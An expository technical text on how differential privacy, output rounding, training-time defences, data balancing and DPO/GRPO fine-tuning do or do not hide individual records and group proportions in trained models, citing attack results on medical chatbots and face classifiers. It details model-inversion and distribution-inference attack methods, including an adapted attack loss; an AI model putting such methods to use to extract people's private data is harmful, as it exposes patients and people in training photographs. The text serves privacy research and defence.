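A training procedure $K$ is $\epsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[K(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon} \, \Pr[K(D_2) \in S]$$

Suppose Anna's phone number appears in one dialogue, and that training without that dialogue has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a chatbot that recites the number. If the dialogue is included, the chance is at most 2.7 in a million at $\epsilon = 1$ and at most 1.1 in a million at $\epsilon = 0.1$.

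For neural networks, developers usually use DP-SGD, which gives a slightly looser version of this guarantee. At every training step, it limits how much any one record can change the weights, then adds enough random noise to mask a change of that size.

The guarantee weakens when several records contain the same detail. If Anna's number appears in 16 dialogues, the factor at $\epsilon = 1$ grows to $e^{16}$, or nearly nine million, which would allow a one-in-a-million chance to become a certainty.

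### Why a proportion gets through

In the ChatDoctor experiments on patients' sex, each model trained on 6,500 dialogues. To raise the share of women from 30% to 50%, someone would have to replace 1,300 men's dialogues with women's. Differential privacy limits the effect of each replacement to a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$, so it limits the effect of all 1,300 to

$$\left(e^{\epsilon}\right)^{1300} = e^{1300\epsilon}$$

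This is about $10^{564}$ at $\epsilon = 1$ and still about 440,000 at $\epsilon = 0.01$. No probability can exceed 1, so such loose limits rule out almost nothing.

A much smaller $\epsilon$ would restore the guarantee but make the result useless. Suppose the hospital only wants to publish how many of the 6,500 patients are women. The standard method adds random noise with an average size of $1/\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 1$, the count is off by about one patient, so anyone can work out the proportion. To bring the factor for 1,300 replacements down to $e$, the hospital would need $\epsilon = 1/1300$, and the count would be off by 1,300 patients on average, or 20 percentage points. Suri and Evans point out that most differentially private methods aim to keep such aggregate figures as accurate as possible.

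Experiments show that models with a loose limit usually do leak, although the limit alone doesn't prove it. The tweets that Wang and colleagues generated under differential privacy revealed the original proportions even at $\epsilon = 1$, and so did texts from Private Evolution, which involves no training. In that method, a language model writes texts, and each private record counts as a vote for the text most like it. The software adds noise to the vote counts, then keeps the winning texts and generates variations of them. The noise is only large enough to hide one vote, so thousands of votes for one topic outweigh it.

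Differential privacy can appear to hide the proportions of groups in a classifier's training data if the attacker's shadow models don't use it too. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022), by Suri, Evans and two colleagues, tested this on a classifier trained on US census data. The attacker had to tell which of two proportions of women the training data contained. Without differential privacy, the attacker was right 82.5% of the time. The attacker's accuracy fell when only the target classifier used differential privacy. When the attacker trained the shadow models with the same $\epsilon$ as the target, accuracy was 86.4% at $\epsilon = 1$ and 91.5% at $\epsilon = 0.12$. Organisations often publish their $\epsilon$, so an attacker could easily match it.

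### Noise and warfarin doses

Strong enough noise can stop an attack that the guarantee doesn't cover, by erasing the pattern the attacker relies on. Fredrikson and colleagues tested this on the warfarin formula. At $\epsilon = 1$, inversion beat guessing the most common VKORC1 type by only about 5 percentage points, compared with up to 22 for the ordinary formula. Inversion also no longer worked better on patients in the training set than on others.

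They then simulated a clinical trial to test how the noise would affect patients. Each simulated patient received a starting dose set by the ordinary formula, a starting dose set by a private formula, or the usual fixed dose of 10 mg. The simulation tracked the patients' blood for 90 days, and regular clinic visits corrected the dose. With $\epsilon$ at 5 or below, the private formulas raised the risk of harms such as stroke, bleeding and death to as much as 1.26 times the risk with the fixed dose. The fixed dose would have been safer for these patients and also more private, because it reveals nothing about anyone's genes. The private formulas showed signs of improving on the fixed dose only at $\epsilon = 20$ or more, where inversion worked almost as well as on the ordinary formula.

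Better algorithms than those of 2014 might add less noise for the same $\epsilon$, but they wouldn't remove the conflict between privacy and usefulness. The attacker exploits the same link between VKORC1 and dose that makes the formula useful to a doctor.

McSherry thinks most of what the warfarin formula reveals is medical knowledge and needs no protection. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) likewise objects to counting general knowledge such as "smoking causes cancer" as a privacy violation. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a response by privacy and cryptography experts to a 2021 paper on the US census, states the same position in its title.

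The argument is much weaker for the make-up of one hospital's records, which is not general knowledge. Huang and colleagues accept that hiding every property of a dataset would leave it useless for training a model, so the hospital has to decide which properties to hide.

### Hiding a class

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *The Secret Revealer*, reported that differential privacy did little to stop their GMI attack. They had trouble training a useful face recogniser with differential privacy, so they ran this test on handwritten digits. Even at $\epsilon = 0.1$, GMI beat an attacker who reconstructed images from public data alone. Lowering $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 sometimes helped the attacker. *The Secret Revealer* suggests that a model prevented from learning individual examples may better learn the general features of a class, and inversion recovers those features.

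Everyone knows the general shape of a 7, so the experiment doesn't show how much a private face recogniser would leak. But there is reason to expect a problem with faces. If a classifier trains on seven photographs of each person, and each photograph counts as one record, the factor for the whole person at $\epsilon = 1$ is $e^7$, or about 1,100. If the developer instead counted all seven as one record, the noise would have to mask everything the classifier learned about that person, including how to recognise them.

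In their 2015 work on faces, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart proposed a simpler defence, which is to round the confidences that a classifier returns. This hinders a black-box attacker, who has to test pixels one at a time. If brightening a pixel moves the confidence from 0.4312 to 0.4315, a classifier that rounds to two decimals returns 0.43 both times, and the attacker can't tell whether the change helped. Rounding does not affect an attacker who has the weights and can compute the exact confidences.

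It also does less to hide proportions. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* tested the extreme case, in which the classifier returns only a label. For a model trained on hand X-rays, the attacker's accuracy at distinguishing training sets with different age profiles fell only from 99.8% to 96.3%. For a face dataset, accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points.

### Defences that mislead the search

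Most recent defences for face classifiers change the classifier's training. MID and BiDO discourage it from keeping more information about a photograph than it needs. TL-DMI trains only part of the network on the private faces. Trap-MID plants a false shortcut that leads the attacker's search away from the real face. NegLS changes the training labels to weaken the gradients the search follows.

A defence of the last two kinds may leave the faces in the model and merely confuse one particular search. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, published in October, checked this by adapting PPA, one of the attacks in Ho and colleagues' comparison. They made its steps ten times larger and replaced its loss with one of two alternatives. One was ordinary cross-entropy, and the other a version that borrows the idea behind NegLS:

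$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j} q_j \log p_j, \qquad q_j = \begin{cases} 1.05 - 0.05/C & \text{for the target name} \\ -0.05/C & \text{for every other name} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_j$ is the classifier's confidence in name $j$, and $C$ is the number of names. With this loss, the gradient doesn't fade as the classifier's confidence in the target name approaches 1, so the search can keep improving the face.

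The table shows results on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs. The last two columns give the share of reconstructions that an evaluation model assigned to the right person, for the published attack and for the best of the three versions.

| Defence | Classifier accuracy | Published attack | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
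| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| NegLS | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |

Adapting the attacks raised measured leakage by a factor of between 1.16 (BiDO) and 6.59 (NegLS). NegLS ranked as the best defence in this table under the published attack, but fell behind both TL-DMI and MID under the adapted attacks. Every defence still helped somewhat, since the adapted attack was also more effective against the undefended classifier. The results also depend on the data. On CelebA, another collection of celebrity faces, adapting the attack raised leakage with NegLS only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

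These percentages come from the kind of evaluation model that Ho and colleagues showed to be unreliable, so they probably overstate how many faces a person would recognise. Smith and colleagues rescored the published attack's images with a second evaluation model, trained to resist small deliberate changes to an image. The rate fell from 82% to 46% for the undefended classifier, but rose from 43% to 90% for a classifier that was itself trained to resist such changes. Neither evaluation model reliably measures likeness. However, the adapted reconstructions were much closer to the private photographs when compared using a face-comparison network, which suggests that the gain against NegLS was real.

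Smith and colleagues also connect leakage with adversarial robustness, a classifier's ability to classify an image correctly after someone has made tiny changes to fool it. They fitted a formula that predicts leakage from accuracy and robustness, using only undefended classifiers and three defences, then applied it to other defences and training methods. Adapting the attack and using the second evaluator raised the formula's fit on these new cases from 0.60 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

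Their explanation is that a robust classifier relies on visible features such as eyes and noses, so its gradients guide a face generator towards the right face. A fragile classifier can rely on faint patterns that people can't see, which don't help the generator draw a face. One test case, AT-AT, deliberately gives up robustness to demonstrate this trade-off and was not built for use. Its leakage on FaceScrub stayed at 5.8% under every version of the attack. It is still unknown whether any practical defence can avoid the trade-off, or whether the link between robustness and leakage holds for text.

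### Changing the proportion itself

The most direct way to hide a proportion is to train on data with a different proportion. If the hospital has 3,000 women's dialogues and 7,000 men's, it can discard 4,000 of the men's at random and train on an even split. In the tests in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, the attacker's accuracy was between 82% and nearly 100% without this kind of undersampling, and between 54% and 60% with it, where 50% is chance.

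The hospital loses 40% of its data, though. It could instead hide the share of women by repeating women's dialogues until the numbers match, but a model is more likely to memorise repeated records, which could expose individual women.

An attacker who knows about the balancing may also be able to infer the original proportions. If they know that the hospital holds 10,000 dialogues and discover that it trained on only 6,000, split evenly between the sexes, they can conclude that one sex accounts for 3,000 of the original dialogues. The researchers tried to use membership inference to estimate how many records a target had discarded, but found that current attacks are too weak.

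Balancing one attribute in the training data can leave clues to it in another. Wang and colleagues give the example of a hospital that removes every dialogue about diabetes. The patients in the remaining dialogues may still be unusually old, and an attacker who knows that diabetes is more common in old age can infer that the hospital treats a lot of it.

For a generative model, the owner can also change the sampling temperature $T$, which raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model would next write "female" with probability 0.3 or "male" with probability 0.7. At $T = 2$, the probability of "female" rises to 0.40, and at $T = 0.5$ it falls to 0.16. But someone who knows the temperature can reverse this calculation, and someone with the weights can set the temperature themselves. High temperatures also make unlikely words more common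 throughout the model's output, including in medical advice.

### Training the model towards a chosen ratio

Balancing the data requires retraining the model, which an owner may not want to do with a chatbot already in use. In 2026, Huang and colleagues proposed training the finished model a little further instead, until the patients it invents match a ratio the owner has chosen, such as 50% women. Their defence uses two methods that normally serve to make a model's answers more helpful or less harmful.

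In direct preference optimization (DPO), the owner has the model continue prompts that an attacker might use, and labels the results. If the share of women is too low, the owner pairs texts about women, $y^+$, with texts about men, $y^-$, and trains the model to prefer the first in each pair. If the share is too high, the owner reverses the pairs. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

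where $x$ is the prompt, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of it, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the preferred texts, relative to the frozen copy, and less likely to write the others.

In each round of group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in the ChatDoctor experiments, the model wrote 500 texts. If women made up less than 47% of the patients, each text about a woman received a reward of 1 and each text about a man received 0. If women made up more than 53%, the rewards were reversed. Training stopped once the share of women was between 47% and 53%.

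The next table shows results for models trained on whole dialogues or, for MedCalc-Bench, whole examples. Errors are in percentage points, and a higher error means better protection, up to roughly the error of a constant guess. Quality is a score for similarity to real doctors' replies on ChatDoctor and the share of correct calculations on MedCalc-Bench.

| Defence | ChatDoctor: generation | Word frequency | Quality | MedCalc-Bench: generation | Word frequency | Quality |
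|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.841 | 1.04 | 0.92 | 37.4% |
| Undersampling | 13.9 | 13.4 | 0.845 | 1.53 | 1.59 | 34.9% |
| Temperature | 9.2 | 28.9 | 0.802 | 2.64 | 1.05 | 30.9% |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 0.842 | 1.55 | 1.39 | 36.8% |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 0.841 | 1.17 | 1.33 | 37.0% |
| Constant guess | 13.0 | 13.0 | n/a | 1.3 | 1.3 | n/a |

DPO and GRPO made the generation attack on ChatDoctor no better than always guessing 50%, with almost no loss of quality. On MedCalc-Bench, they lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, compared with 2.5 points for undersampling and 6.5 for temperature. The attack's errors on MedCalc-Bench are weaker evidence of protection, because the undefended attack was barely better than a constant guess. On ChatDoctor, undersampling protected against both attacks with no measured loss of quality, so an owner who can still retrain has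 little reason to prefer DPO or GRPO there.

### What the fitted defence leaves open

DPO and GRPO both steer the estimate that an attacker gets by counting patients in generated text. Huang and colleagues expect them to mislead the word-frequency attack as well, provided the words used about women and about men stay the same and only the mix changes. If $q$ is the share of generated texts about women, the share of all texts that contain a word $v$ is

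$$\mu_v = q\,P(v \mid \text{woman}) + (1-q)\,P(v \mid \text{man})$$

Suppose "her" appears in 60% of texts about women and 5% of texts about men. Moving $q$ from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the overall frequency of "her" from 21.5% to 32.5%, just as training on an even split would. If this assumption held exactly, the word-frequency attack would also estimate about 50% every time, and its average error on ChatDoctor would be about 13 points. The measured errors were 6.9 and 8.2 points, so some words must still have followed the true share.

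The protection also weakens when the attacker uses different prompts. Huang and colleagues tested four prompts they had not used in the defence. The generation attack's average error was 11.7 points against DPO and 7.6 against GRPO, compared with 4.2 with no defence. They take this as evidence that the defence carries over to new prompts, but an attacker facing GRPO would still do much better than by guessing. With the prompt "Imagine someone explaining their health concerns to ChatDoctor during a consultation", the error against GRPO was only 4.6 points.

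On these prompts, the frequency of "her" still correlated at more than 0.9 with the true share of women under both methods. Under DPO, the correlation for "female" changed from 0.80 to −0.45, so models trained on data with more women now tended to use the word less, which suggests that the training had overshot. The reversal would fool an attacker whose shadow models had no defence, but an attacker who applied DPO to the shadow models could learn the reversed pattern. Each DPO run took less than half an hour on two graphics processors, so treating 35 shadow models would add less than a day. Huang and colleagues do not report testing such an attack, and the results for private census classifiers and for NegLS are good reasons to test it.

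The owner also has to choose a target ratio that doesn't reveal the true one. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues used DPO to steer the share of dialogues about mental disorders towards 5%, but the true share was 5.1%, so the attack's error fell from 2.9 points to 0.6. A public figure, such as the national rate, would be a safer target than a rounded version of the hospital's own rate.

A successful defence would also mislead auditors. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could use their defence to conceal demographic bias in the training data. For example, a hospital with few elderly patients could train its chatbot to generate many fictional ones, without making its advice to the elderly any safer.

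### Guarantees for proportions

None of these ways of changing a ratio comes with a proof. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022), by Chen and Ohrimenko, offers one, but for published statistics rather than trained models. In one test, an attacker had to decide whether the share of people with a certain income level was 45% or 55%. The attacker was right 75% of the time without the defence and about half the time with it.

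Wang and colleagues prove a limit for text with QuanText, which rewrites the dataset before anyone sees it or trains on it:

1. Choose the attributes to preserve roughly, such as a tweet's topic and sentiment.
2. Use public data to draw up $\gamma$ alternative sets of proportions.
3. Find the $k$ alternatives closest to the real proportions, and pick one of them at random.
4. Have a language model rewrite the private texts to fit the chosen proportions, reusing phrases from the originals. A positive tweet about climate change might become a negative one that still mentions clean energy.

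If only one attribute matters, such as a patient's sex, a release can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing the exact proportion by at most $\gamma/k$. With $\gamma = 20$ alternatives and a random choice among the nearest $k = 10$, the chance at most doubles. The proof assumes that the language model follows its instructions perfectly and that the style of a text reveals no information.

The limit loosens quickly as the number of attributes grows. The tweets had one set of proportions for the five topics, plus one for stance and one for sentiment within each topic, which makes 11 sets. The factor is then $(\gamma/k)^{11}$, or 2,048 when $\gamma/k$ is 2. An attacker who began with a one-in-10,000 chance could end with a 20% chance. When $\gamma/k$ is 3, the limit exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

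QuanText did better in practice than this suggests. For the share of tweets about abortion, lowering $\gamma/k$ from 12 to 2 raised the attacker's error from about 1 percentage point to 10, while a combined measure of usefulness fell from 0.85 to 0.77. That measure compares the meaning, length and attributes of the rewritten texts with the originals. To change the share of patients with digestive disorders, however, QuanText has to give some patients a different diagnosis. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the doctors' advice in the rewritten dialogues was still correct, which is the most important check for a hospital.
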